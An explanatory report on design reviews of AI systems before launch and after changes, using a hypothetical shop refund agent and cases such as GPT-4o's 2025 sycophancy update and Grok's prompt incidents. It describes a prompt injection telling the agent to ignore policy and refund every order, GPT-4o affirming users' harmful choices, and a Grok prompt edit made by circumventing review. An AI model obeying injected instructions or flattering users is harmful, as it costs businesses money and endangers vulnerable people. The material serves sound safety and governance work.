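# Design reviews of AI systems before launch and after changes: what they ask and how they decide

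## What a design review before deployment is

A design review of an AI system is a structured examination of the whole system and its intended use that ends in a decision to launch, launch with conditions, or not launch. Organisations hold one before deployment, meaning before the developer's own staff or the public put the system into real use. Some hold another after a change, though it is hard to decide which changes call for one. CDDO's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a guide for UK government projects, recommends a mixed team for this kind of work, made up of engineers, security staff, lawyers, end users and people who know the business, and ideally led by one named governance officer.

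The term "design review" is older than AI. The US Department of Energy's *Design Review* defines it as a formal, documented way of determining whether a proposed design meets the customer's requirements and will work. That is about half of what a review of an AI system needs to cover. The review also needs to cover safety, which Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* concerns harm to others, including harm from a system doing exactly what its owner intended.

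A hypothetical online shop receives 10,000 customer emails a day and wants an AI support assistant to answer them. The assistant reads each email and its attachments, looks up the order, writes a reply, and can refund up to €200 without a person's approval. This makes it an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. Its requirements are to answer within minutes and refund everyone whose complaint looks sound. Even if it meets them perfectly, a customer who works out what a sound complaint looks like can repeatedly collect refunds they aren't owed.

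### How a review differs from tests, audits and assessments

Several other activities resemble a design review, and people use the names loosely. None of them has to end in a decision about launching.

A model evaluation measures behaviour. The shop might run 1,000 old emails through the assistant and count the refunds it should not have paid. If it finds three, the reviewers must decide whether roughly 30 a day is tolerable, and whether hostile senders could raise the number. The count is also less reliable than it looks. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants, warns that tools, memory and other parts of the set-up can change results substantially. It adds that the worst behaviour found in a test is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. In one of its examples, from April 2025, OpenAI's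 tests reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become so agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

Red teaming searches for failures. A red team writes hostile emails to the assistant until one extracts money, then writes more to find other failures. A successful attack proves that a failure exists but gives little idea of how common it will be among ordinary customers. Singapore AISI cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems already in production, so if any successful attack blocked a launch, few products would be on the market.

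People disagree about what red teaming covers. Khlaaf objects that a red team in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation notices and responds to a staged attack, while AI developers use the word for trying to make a model produce something harmful, which is closer to stress testing. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue for a much broader exercise that begins when somebody first proposes the system and examines users, incentives and governance as well as the model. Such an exercise would cover much of what a design review covers. But Majumdar and colleagues also hold that an organisation need not address every risk the team finds, so somebody still has to decide which risks to address.

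An audit checks a system against a standard written in advance, so it can miss problems the standard doesn't cover. For example, the shop's payment code could pass an audit of how it stores card numbers without the auditor ever checking whether a stranger can trick the software into making a payment.

An impact assessment describes effects on people. Microsoft says in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that its assessment process guides teams to think through foreseeable uses that the system wasn't designed or tested for. Teams must also notify a central office of uses that could affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. For the shop, an assessment would identify the customer with poor written English whose valid claim the assistant keeps refusing. A red team focused on attackers would probably never look for that customer.

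A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Developers of the most capable models have their own versions. A safety case comes closest to a design review, but the developer typically writes it. In the review, someone with the power to refuse reads the argument and decides whether to accept it.

A review uses the results of all five activities. A small company may have results from only one or two of them, and the review then records the gaps as a finding. A large company has more. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. One of the sensitive-use reviews covered Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars inside a customer's office software. Reviewers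 and the company's red team first identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in documents and web pages. The product team then built evaluations for those risks and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission, and it can access only what the user can access. Microsoft released it to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to everyone in June.

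That is a launch with conditions, and it shows the order of work well. But Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to the attacks without giving rates, so an outsider cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

### Why reviewers examine the system and not the model

Singapore AISI defines a model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as an interface or content filters, into an application that people can use. For a review the system also has to include the prompts, data, tools, permissions and human staff around the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, write this wider object as a tuple:

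S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

Here M is the model, C is how the system assembles its prompt, D is the data it can reach, T is its tools, A is its authority, and H is human oversight and incident response.

Suppose the shop uses one model in two ways. In January the model drafts replies, and a clerk reads each draft before sending it. In March the shop connects the refund tool and moves the clerk to other work. An email then arrives with an attachment that contains an instruction to ignore the return policy and refund every order on the account. This is a prompt injection, text placed in a model's input to make it follow instructions its operator did not intend. If the model obeys, the clerk in January sees an odd draft and deletes it, but in March the refunds go out without anyone checking them. An evaluation of the model alone would return the same score in both months, because M is identical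 and only T, A and H have changed.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that tool access and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size. They rate a public chatbot without tools as medium priority and an agent with access to email, calendar and browser as high priority, but they treat these ratings as judgements to be adjusted for the domain and the controls in place. They also write risk as R = f(E, F, I, D, O). E is exposure, meaning how many users, documents and channels can reach the system; F is how feasible an attack is; I is the attack's impact; D is how mature the defences are; and O is how well the organisation can reconstruct events afterwards. They don't define f, so the formula can't be used to calculate risk, but it is a decent checklist.

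Khlaaf reaches a similar conclusion from safety engineering, arguing that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A self-driving system that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in a storm, and aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design, not a generic vehicle. Khlaaf considers it hopeless to assess a model for every conceivable task at once because it has too many applications.

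Model testing is still useful because some faults carry over into every product that uses the model. Before releasing the image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft tested the raw model without filters and found that hostile prompts could make it produce a limited number of harmful images. It then tested the model again with filters on. A company that buys a model can rarely repeat such tests, so it needs the supplier's results and then a review of everything it has added.

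### Three older practices

Reviewers did not invent their questions for AI. Most of them come from software security, from engineering and from the running of large websites.

Threat modelling is the security contribution. Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* describes it as the analysis of representations of a system, such as diagrams, to bring out security and privacy concerns. Its best-known form is a set of four questions that the security engineer Adam Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends the exact wording of each:

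1. "What are we working on?" Asking what "we are building" would drag in everything the team has already built, which is expensive to reopen.
2. "What can go wrong?" Asking for "threats" starts an argument about what a threat is, and shuts out people who lack the jargon.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Fixing is only one option. A team can also remove the feature, pass the risk to someone else or accept it.
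4. "Did we do a good job?" This covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto prefers "a good enough job".

Reviewers of AI agents can keep the four questions, but they need a wider view than Shostack recommends. Shostack would have the mobile app team review the app and the server team review the server, because a wider scope leaves a smaller share of findings that anyone can act on. This is sensible for ordinary software but suits the shop's assistant poorly. Its email reader and refund tool are each routine on their own, but when a model connects them, a stranger's email can trigger a payment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang find risks most urgent where untrusted content, private data and external actions combine, and in many companies no single team is responsible for that combination.

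Khlaaf raises a different objection, that threat modelling protects a system from outside threats, while safety work is meant to stop the system from harming the people and things around it. Nobody attacked the system in the case of the customer whose claim was wrongly refused, so a team that looks only for attackers will miss it. Shostack's second question is broad enough to cover the case, if the people answering it don't consider only attacks out of habit.

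Failure analysis comes from engineering. In its standard form, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a design can fail and trace what follows. Khlaaf explains why the method transfers poorly to AI systems. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, such as the mean time between failures. Software fails systematically, because of its design, and will fail the same way again until somebody changes the design. Machine-learning models add behaviour that nobody specified. Failure analysis works well if the shop's order database goes offline, but if the model misreads the return policy, no part has broken and there is no failure rate to look up. Khlaaf recommends methods that start from hazards at the level of the whole system, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. It is still worth asking what happens when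 a part fails, though reviewers mostly can't calculate how likely the failure is.

Web companies contributed the launch checklist and the use of specialists to approve launches. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, has teams explain what happens when a machine dies or a network link fails, how they will detect the failure, and how the service will degrade if an outside supplier goes down. It also lists a security design review. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes the specialists who ran the process and approved launches they judged safe, at a time when Google sometimes made 70 launches a week. Kirsch (2017), in *Reliable Launches at Scale*, adds that a common checklist helped make review results reproducible, and that Google later automated it.

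Google's engineers learned to keep the list of review questions short because they had seen colleagues sidestep any process that felt like a burden. At one point a new question needed a vice president's approval. Later, each question had to be justified, ideally by a past launch disaster. That rule works less well for new kinds of product, which have few past disasters to learn from. When Google moved into mobile phones with Android, its reviewers could no longer count on fixing a fault within hours, and they had to work out from first principles which old questions still applied. Teams that launch AI agents face much the same problem.

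### A one-page form for the shop

The form below puts five questions to the shop's assistant. The answers are the kind a team could give in a first hour.

**System:** support assistant, version 1. **Intended use:** answering customers' emails about orders, with refunds up to €200.

| Question | First rough answer | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What is the worst plausible output? | Repeated refunds to people who are not owed them, or a reply that contains another customer's address | Whether the €200 limit applies per refund, per order or per customer |
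| Where does the data go? | Emails, attachments and order records go to the model's supplier and into the shop's logs; replies go to the sender | How long the supplier keeps them, and who can read the logs |
| Who can influence what the system reads? | Anyone with an email address | Whether order records contain notes that customers typed |
| What happens when a part fails? | If the model is unavailable, emails wait for staff | Whether the assistant can still pay when the order lookup fails |
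| Which risks will the shop prevent, detect or accept? | Prevent refunds to any account but the one that paid; detect unusual daily totals; accept some clumsy replies | What total should raise an alarm, and who responds at night |

**Provisional decision:** launch for drafting only, with refunds off until the shop has settled the limit and the lookup failure.

The "unknown" column matters most. For example, if the assistant can pay only one refund of up to €200 per email, 10,000 emails in a day could lead to losses of at most €2 million. If it can pay several refunds per email, the €200 limit doesn't cap the day's losses, though the team that wrote it probably believed it did. Nobody expects to lose €2 million in a day, and estimating plausible losses takes more care than multiplying these numbers.

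Hashemi Natanzi and Tang offer a longer list, with eight questions for a risk review before deployment. The summary below applies them to the shop.

| Heading in the survey | What the shop would have to answer | Nearest question on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What can the assistant do outside the conversation, and which actions are irreversible or high-impact? | Worst output, in part |
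| Trust boundaries | What untrusted content can reach its prompt, memory or tools? | Who can influence it |
| Data exposure | What private data can it retrieve, produce, store or log? | Where data goes |
| Tool containment | Do fixed rules limit which tools it can call, and how? | Prevent, in part |
| Human oversight | Which actions need a person's approval, and does that person see a faithful preview? | Prevent, in part |
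| Evaluation | Has anyone tested it against prompt injection, privacy probes and misuse of tools? | None |
| Observability | Can staff reconstruct afterwards what it read, did and had approval for? | Detect, in part |
| Recovery | Can the shop roll back a bad update or a harmful action? | Part failure, in part |

The worst gap in the shop's form is that it has no line for evidence, so a team could fill in all five answers from memory without testing anything. The form also has no counterpart to Shostack's fourth question, and it doesn't require the team to list the assistant's powers one by one. The team will consider a power only if someone thinks of it while imagining the worst output.

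The survey's list has gaps because its subject is attacks. No question covers an ordinary outage at the model's supplier, since the item on recovery concerns bad updates, poisoned documents, leaked credentials and harmful actions. None requires the team to name the worst result and say how bad it would be. The wrongly refused customer is missing again, even though Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count fairness among the aims of a secure system. The list also has no place to record a risk that the organisation has considered and accepted. CDDO treats accepting a risk as a legitimate option, alongside avoiding it, limiting it or shifting it to someone else.

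Both lists also start too late to question whether the system should use AI at all. DoD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a US defence department checklist for responsible AI, overlaps with them on anticipated failures, access to data and a way to stop the system. It also has teams say whether AI suits the task and whether it achieves anything a simpler tool could not. At the shop, a web form with a fixed return policy behind it could settle many refund requests without processing free text from strangers, and the assistant could just write replies.

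## Which changes call for a new review

A review describes a system as it was on one day, and the shop will probably start editing its assistant within a week. A change is material if it could make an answer from the last review false, whatever the size of the edit. Restyling the staff dashboard might change 5,000 lines of code without affecting any of the five answers on the shop's form. Adding the seven words "when in doubt, side with the customer" to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every email) could change who gets money.

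Almost any edit could in principle affect almost anything, so a workable rule is to call for a new review only when somebody can name the earlier answer at risk and describe how the change would make it false. The original review therefore has to record specific answers, such as "the assistant refunds only the account that paid". If a team wrote only "the assistant is safe", it will never find a definite reason to reopen the question, because no later change would clearly make that statement false.

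### What each kind of change can falsify

| Change | Example at the shop | Answer it can falsify |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new model obeys instructions in attachments more readily | Worst output: the old test results describe a different model |
| System prompt | "When in doubt, side with the customer" | Worst output: doubtful claims now succeed more often |
| Tool or permission | The assistant can change delivery addresses | Worst output: a thief can redirect a parcel, and the €200 limit doesn't apply to goods |
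| Data source | The assistant reads product reviews before replying | Who can influence it: anyone who can post a review |
| User group | Business customers share one account among many employees | Where data goes: a reply can show one employee's order to another |
| Scale | 40,000 emails a day in place of 10,000 | Detect: the staff who investigate alarms can't keep up |
| Supplier's unannounced update | The supplier changes the model behind the same name, or keeps emails for longer | Potentially all five |
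| Staffing | The night clerk moves to another job | Part failure: nobody answers the emails that wait for staff |

New tools and data sources are the easiest changes to judge because the team can trace what each one adds. Changes to settings are easier to overlook. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank on regulation, gives the example of a retailer whose software ranks job applicants. The HR department uses the vendor's settings screen to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In another version of the example, the department retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. This is routine maintenance with the same kind of data, but it may slightly change how accurate the model is for different demographic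 groups.

Growth in volume can call for a new review even if the system's behaviour hasn't changed. The shop might tolerate 30 wrongful refunds a day at launch because a clerk can check refunds by hand and catch most of the wrongful ones. Once volume has quadrupled, the same failure rate produces 120 a day, which may be too many for the clerk to catch.

The way people use a system can change even when nobody edits it. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank job candidates themselves, but they begin to use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates. The assistant is now being used in a sensitive area, though nobody decided that it should be. A trigger that depends on edits will miss this, so somebody has to look at real conversations from time to time and compare them with the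 intended use on the form.

An unannounced update by a supplier poses a similar problem, because the shop has no edit of its own to log. The shop can ask for a fixed model version and for notice of changes. It probably needs both in the contract, because CERRE finds that the EU's AI Act largely doesn't specify how companies in a supply chain should notify each other of modifications. The shop can also run the same few hundred test emails every morning and look for changed replies. That would reveal a new model fairly quickly, but it wouldn't reveal that the supplier had started keeping customers' emails for longer.

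### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A change can also go through a multi-stage review and still do harm. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it sought users' approval at the expense of honest answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, including one who told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

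The update came from post-training, the stage in which a developer adjusts a trained model's behaviour. During part of that stage, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI had several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

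The updated model then went through OpenAI's normal review:

1. Offline evaluations scored it on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
2. Internal experts spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations checked it against a bar that could block the launch. These mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, OpenAI adds tests for severe risks such as bioweapons, and red teaming.
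4. An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one.

OpenAI tests small adjustments independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. In this case the combined model did well because no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI's specification for its models discourages sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research hadn't become part of the deployment process. OpenAI did have evaluations of hallucination and deception, though it had used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

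Some of the expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, though they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and good test results, and it launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked it. It now calls this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

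The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judged the test partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had trained the updated model on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to get good ratings will do well on that measure whether or not its answers are good.

Even so, nobody can yet apply "trust the testers" as a rule, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel that something is off about a model that later turns out fine. If they feel this about every model, acting on it would stop every launch. A more usable rule would be to hold the launch until someone has turned the impression into a specific question and tested it. Here the question might have been whether the model agrees with a user who is plainly wrong, which a small team could have checked in a day or so.

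By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The system prompt edit was also a material change, made in a hurry to a product that, according to OpenAI, has 500 million weekly users. Any organisation that requires reviews needs a quick review process for emergencies like this, followed by a fuller review.

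OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only contrary evidence is proxy measurements or testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. It now says that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promises to tell users about subtle changes, but this does not commit it to a full review of each one.

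The way people used ChatGPT had also drifted in this case. OpenAI says people were seeking deeply personal advice from it far more than a year earlier, so flattery had become more dangerous even before OpenAI changed the reward signals. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the new rules work. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent check. It also asked who had approved the update and what result would have stopped it.

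### Grok's prompt changes

OpenAI's reviewers saw the change and approved it. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, one harmful edit bypassed review in 2025, and another may never have seemed to need review. Both affected Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the Grok bot's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Users who asked about unrelated matters, such as business software, got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorized and had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* includes the full statement, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the same admission. xAI did not name the person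 or explain how they got past the review. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the company had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

xAI promised three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't modify them without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock.

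The next failure came less than two months later. According to xAI's account, reproduced on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, at about 11 pm on 7 July an update to code upstream of the bot caused the system to append old, discarded instructions to what the model received. The language model was unchanged. Grok began to post extremist replies, and xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 the next afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the same explanation.

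xAI says that before it connects a new model to Grok, it tests the model alone and then tests the whole bot, including its prompt and tools. It doesn't say whether the upstream update went through any of this. Its engineers later removed and restored lines of the old instructions to find the ones responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, which any reviewer would have queried. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. That sounds like ordinary advice on good manners, but in a thread full of hate speech it led Grok to produce more. Strangers had always been able to write text that Grok would read, and the old instructions gave that text much more influence over the replies. A reviewer who read the line by itself, without asking who writes the posts, would probably have approved it.

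A second possible cause is an edit to Grok's public instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI edited them over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that the antisemitic posts came afterwards. xAI did not include this instruction in its list of responsible lines. Outsiders can't tell how much it contributed, but if it did contribute, publishing the prompts failed to prevent the harm.

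One lesson for the shop is to check the complete text that reaches the model, not just the file where the team keeps its prompt. An automatic comparison with the last reviewed text would have flagged both changes to Grok, unless the person who got around the review in May could also have switched off the comparison.

### How the law defines a change that matters

Lawmakers face the same problem as the shop, but their triggers must also work when a company would rather avoid a new review. The EU, California and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have each chosen a different trigger.

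The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to CERRE, the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. If a customer made the change, the customer takes on the provider's duties. These rules do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that a recent amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and gave systems built into regulated products until 2 August 2028.

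The Act isn't quite consistent about how certain the effect on compliance must be. The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected" as a result. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. The recital's wording is closer to the idea of a material change. It is also more practical, because under the definition a company would have to assess a change to find out whether an assessment was required.

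The definition also depends on having an earlier assessment to compare with. CERRE points out that general-purpose assistants usually have none, so it is unclear what a modification should be measured against. Where there is an assessment, the provider can choose strategically how broadly to write it, because a broader one makes more later changes count as "foreseen".

Live experiments are another grey area. CERRE notes that a company running an A/B test inside an existing service might be researching the new version or might already have deployed it, and that the Act's research exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. Either way, the design review has to happen before the test, because users in an A/B test get real replies and can be harmed by them.

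California's SB 53 uses a similar phrase but imposes a lighter duty. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, as the National Law Review explains, which is far more than the shop will use. An older, broader state law requires developers to document training data whenever they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Both duties are to publish information, and neither requires a decision about whether the launch should go ahead.

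Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework says which changes trigger a new review, that commitment becomes legally binding, which might encourage companies to word it carefully or to keep it vague.

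The FDA has the most developed answer, because makers of medical devices want to keep improving their software without applying for permission each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a maker submit a plan for future changes along with the device itself. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission for each. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, lists the plan's three parts:

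- a description of the modifications, saying what will change;
- a modification protocol, saying how the maker will develop, validate and introduce each change;
- an impact assessment of the benefits, risks and safeguards, for each change singly and for all of them cumulatively.

The changes may be automatic or manual, and may apply to every device or only to those at a single hospital, but they must stay within the device's intended use. A new submission is needed for a change outside the plan, a departure from its protocol, or most changes to the plan itself.

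The shop could adopt a similar plan that lets staff reword the greeting and update the opening hours and product list, as long as the assistant first handles a fixed set of 4,000 test emails without exceeding a stated limit on wrongful refunds. Any change that affects the refund rules, the assistant's tools or the sources it reads would fall outside the plan. Reviewers would do more work at the start, but most weekly edits would then need no meeting. The drawback is that the plan can cover only changes that people anticipated, and it relies on tests that may miss problems. It would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the model passed the tests OpenAI had.

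A plan for one system also doesn't cover the other systems that depend on it. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky surgery would be for each patient. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set the sensitivity of the ward alarms. The fourth allocates beds using the third system's output. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on newer patients, within its approved plan, and makes it more accurate for elderly people. A "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so the ward alarms may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. No single system has undergone a substantial modification. Someone at the hospital has to be responsible for knowing which other systems use the score, since the vendors are badly placed to know.

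### Ten small changes

Suppose the shop reopens its review whenever a change raises the rate of wrongful refunds by more than 20% over the previous version. It then makes ten changes, and each raises the rate by 10%. None of them trips the threshold, but together they multiply the rate by

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

If the shop started with 30 wrongful refunds a day, it now has about 78.

If reviewers compare each new version with the last one they approved, the second change crosses the threshold, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. This helps only if they also remember the original level. If they approve the 21% rise, reset the baseline and do the same after every second change, they will hold five reviews and still end up at 78 a day. So they also need a fixed ceiling. The sixth change would breach a ceiling of 50 a day, bringing the figure to about 53.

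All of this assumes that the shop knows its true failure rate, which it probably doesn't. In a test of 1,000 emails, a 10% rise means an expected 3.3 wrongful refunds instead of 3, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To detect it by comparing two samples (at a 5% significance level and 80% power), the shop would need roughly 550,000 emails for each version, or nearly two months of its email. To detect the accumulated 2.6-fold rise, it would need about 3,700 for each version. Comparing with a distant baseline is therefore not only better policy but also makes drift easier to detect. Even so, a shop with a test set of realistic size may not notice the drift until most of it has happened.

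A threshold also covers only what the shop has chosen to measure. This is the best argument for a full review at fixed intervals, in which the team answers all five questions from scratch. CERRE suggests a similar periodic reassessment for the AI Act, to check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification.

The case against reviewing more often is that people stop reviewing carefully. If the shop makes five changes a week and each gets a three-hour meeting of four people, it will spend 3,120 hours a year on reviews, close to two full-time jobs, mostly on edits to opening hours. Reviewers will eventually approve changes without reading them, and engineers will find ways around the process, as some at Google did. CERRE also argues that too broad a trigger would discourage companies from improving their systems at all, and it wants regulators to weigh the cost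 of even the periodic check. The objection is a good one, even though several companies that would bear such costs, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which CERRE's paper appears. The paper's views are the author's own.

But it is mostly an objection to treating every change alike. Under EU product safety guidance, as summarised by CERRE, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a substantial modification doesn't affect. The shop can follow the same principle by having the person making each change spend ten minutes checking the five answers and writing down which ones the change could make false. That takes about 43 hours a year. If the change affects none of them, or falls within the plan, it goes ahead. If it could make one answer false, the reviewers review that answer and the tests behind it again. A new model version, or a new tool that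 can move money or goods, gets the full review.

The ten-minute check is the weak point because the person filling it in wants the change to go out. A second person could re-read a random sample of the "none" answers each month, which would at least show how often they are wrong. The full review still needs a fixed date, whatever the log contains. An interval of six months seems reasonable for the shop, but that is a guess. A team that changes its model every few weeks would want a shorter one.

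## The worst output that is plausible

The first line of the shop's form is the hardest to fill in specifically enough to check later. A system's worst plausible output is the most harmful reply or action for which reviewers can describe a realistic path from the system's design and use. Teams tend to name either the worst output they can imagine or the error they see most often instead.

The worst conceivable refund loss at the shop is €2 million in a day, but that figure doesn't help the team plan, because any system that handles money has an equally alarming one. The typical error is a €15 refund for a mug that wasn't broken. Errors like that will happen, but a team that plans only for them will conclude that it needs no safeguards.

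Suppose instead that a customer finds a type of complaint that the assistant always accepts, and posts it on a bargain-hunting forum on a Friday evening. Over the weekend, 300 people send it in and collect an average of €90 each, and nobody at the shop checks the totals until Monday. The shop loses €27,000. These numbers are guesses, but colleagues can dispute each one, and someone can find out whether anybody checks the totals on a Sunday.

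An agent's outputs include its actions. Reviewers who think only of text will miss a fraudulent refund that goes out with a polite reply. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, recommend considering every action that a tool could enable, and asking first whether the system needs the tool at all. Nobody could consider every action a web browser enables, but the shop's assistant has only a few tools. Its email tool is for answering the sender. If the assistant can also set the recipient, it can send order records to a stranger, and the team will notice this only if it lists what the tool permits as well as what it is for.

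A candidate is plausible if reviewers can name who does what, what the system returns or does, and who is hurt.

| Candidate | Who does what | What the assistant returns or does | Who is hurt | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend refunds | 300 forum readers send the same complaint | Pays each of them | The shop | Yes |
| Leaked address | An abusive former partner writes from an old shared account and asks where the parcel is going | States the new delivery address | The person who moved away | Yes |
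| Missed danger | A customer reports that a charger caught fire | Refunds the charger and closes the case | Other people who own one | Yes |
| €2 million day | Every sender demands the maximum | Pays them all | The shop | No: nobody can say what would make 10,000 customers do this at once |
| Power cut | Unknown | None of its tools reaches the electricity grid | Unknown | No |

An empty cell may only mean that none of the reviewers knows how fraudsters work. The rejected candidates are worth keeping on file, with the reason each was rejected, so that someone better informed can reconsider them.

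The test also doesn't show how likely a candidate output is. Khlaaf distinguishes a hazard, which is a condition that can result in harm, from a risk, which also includes the probability and severity of that harm. Completing a row of the table identifies a hazard, so reviewers still need a rough idea of how often the output would occur. They also need enough candidates to begin with.

### Finding candidates

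Past failures, at the company or elsewhere, are the easiest place to start. For each one, the team asks which part of its own system could produce the same result. One incident directly relevant to the shop involved a single wrong answer.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything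 on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. It also saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent. In a message to a mailing list of lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. He still expects many similar cases. The tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot and no copy of the contract terms the airline relied on. A company that could document careful testing might do better.

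The danger for the shop is that if the assistant misstates the returns policy, it will probably do so to everyone who asks. If it misinforms 100 customers a day and each loses €40, the shop could owe €4,000 a day, even without an attacker. Turning off the refund tool wouldn't prevent this, because the harm comes from the reply itself.

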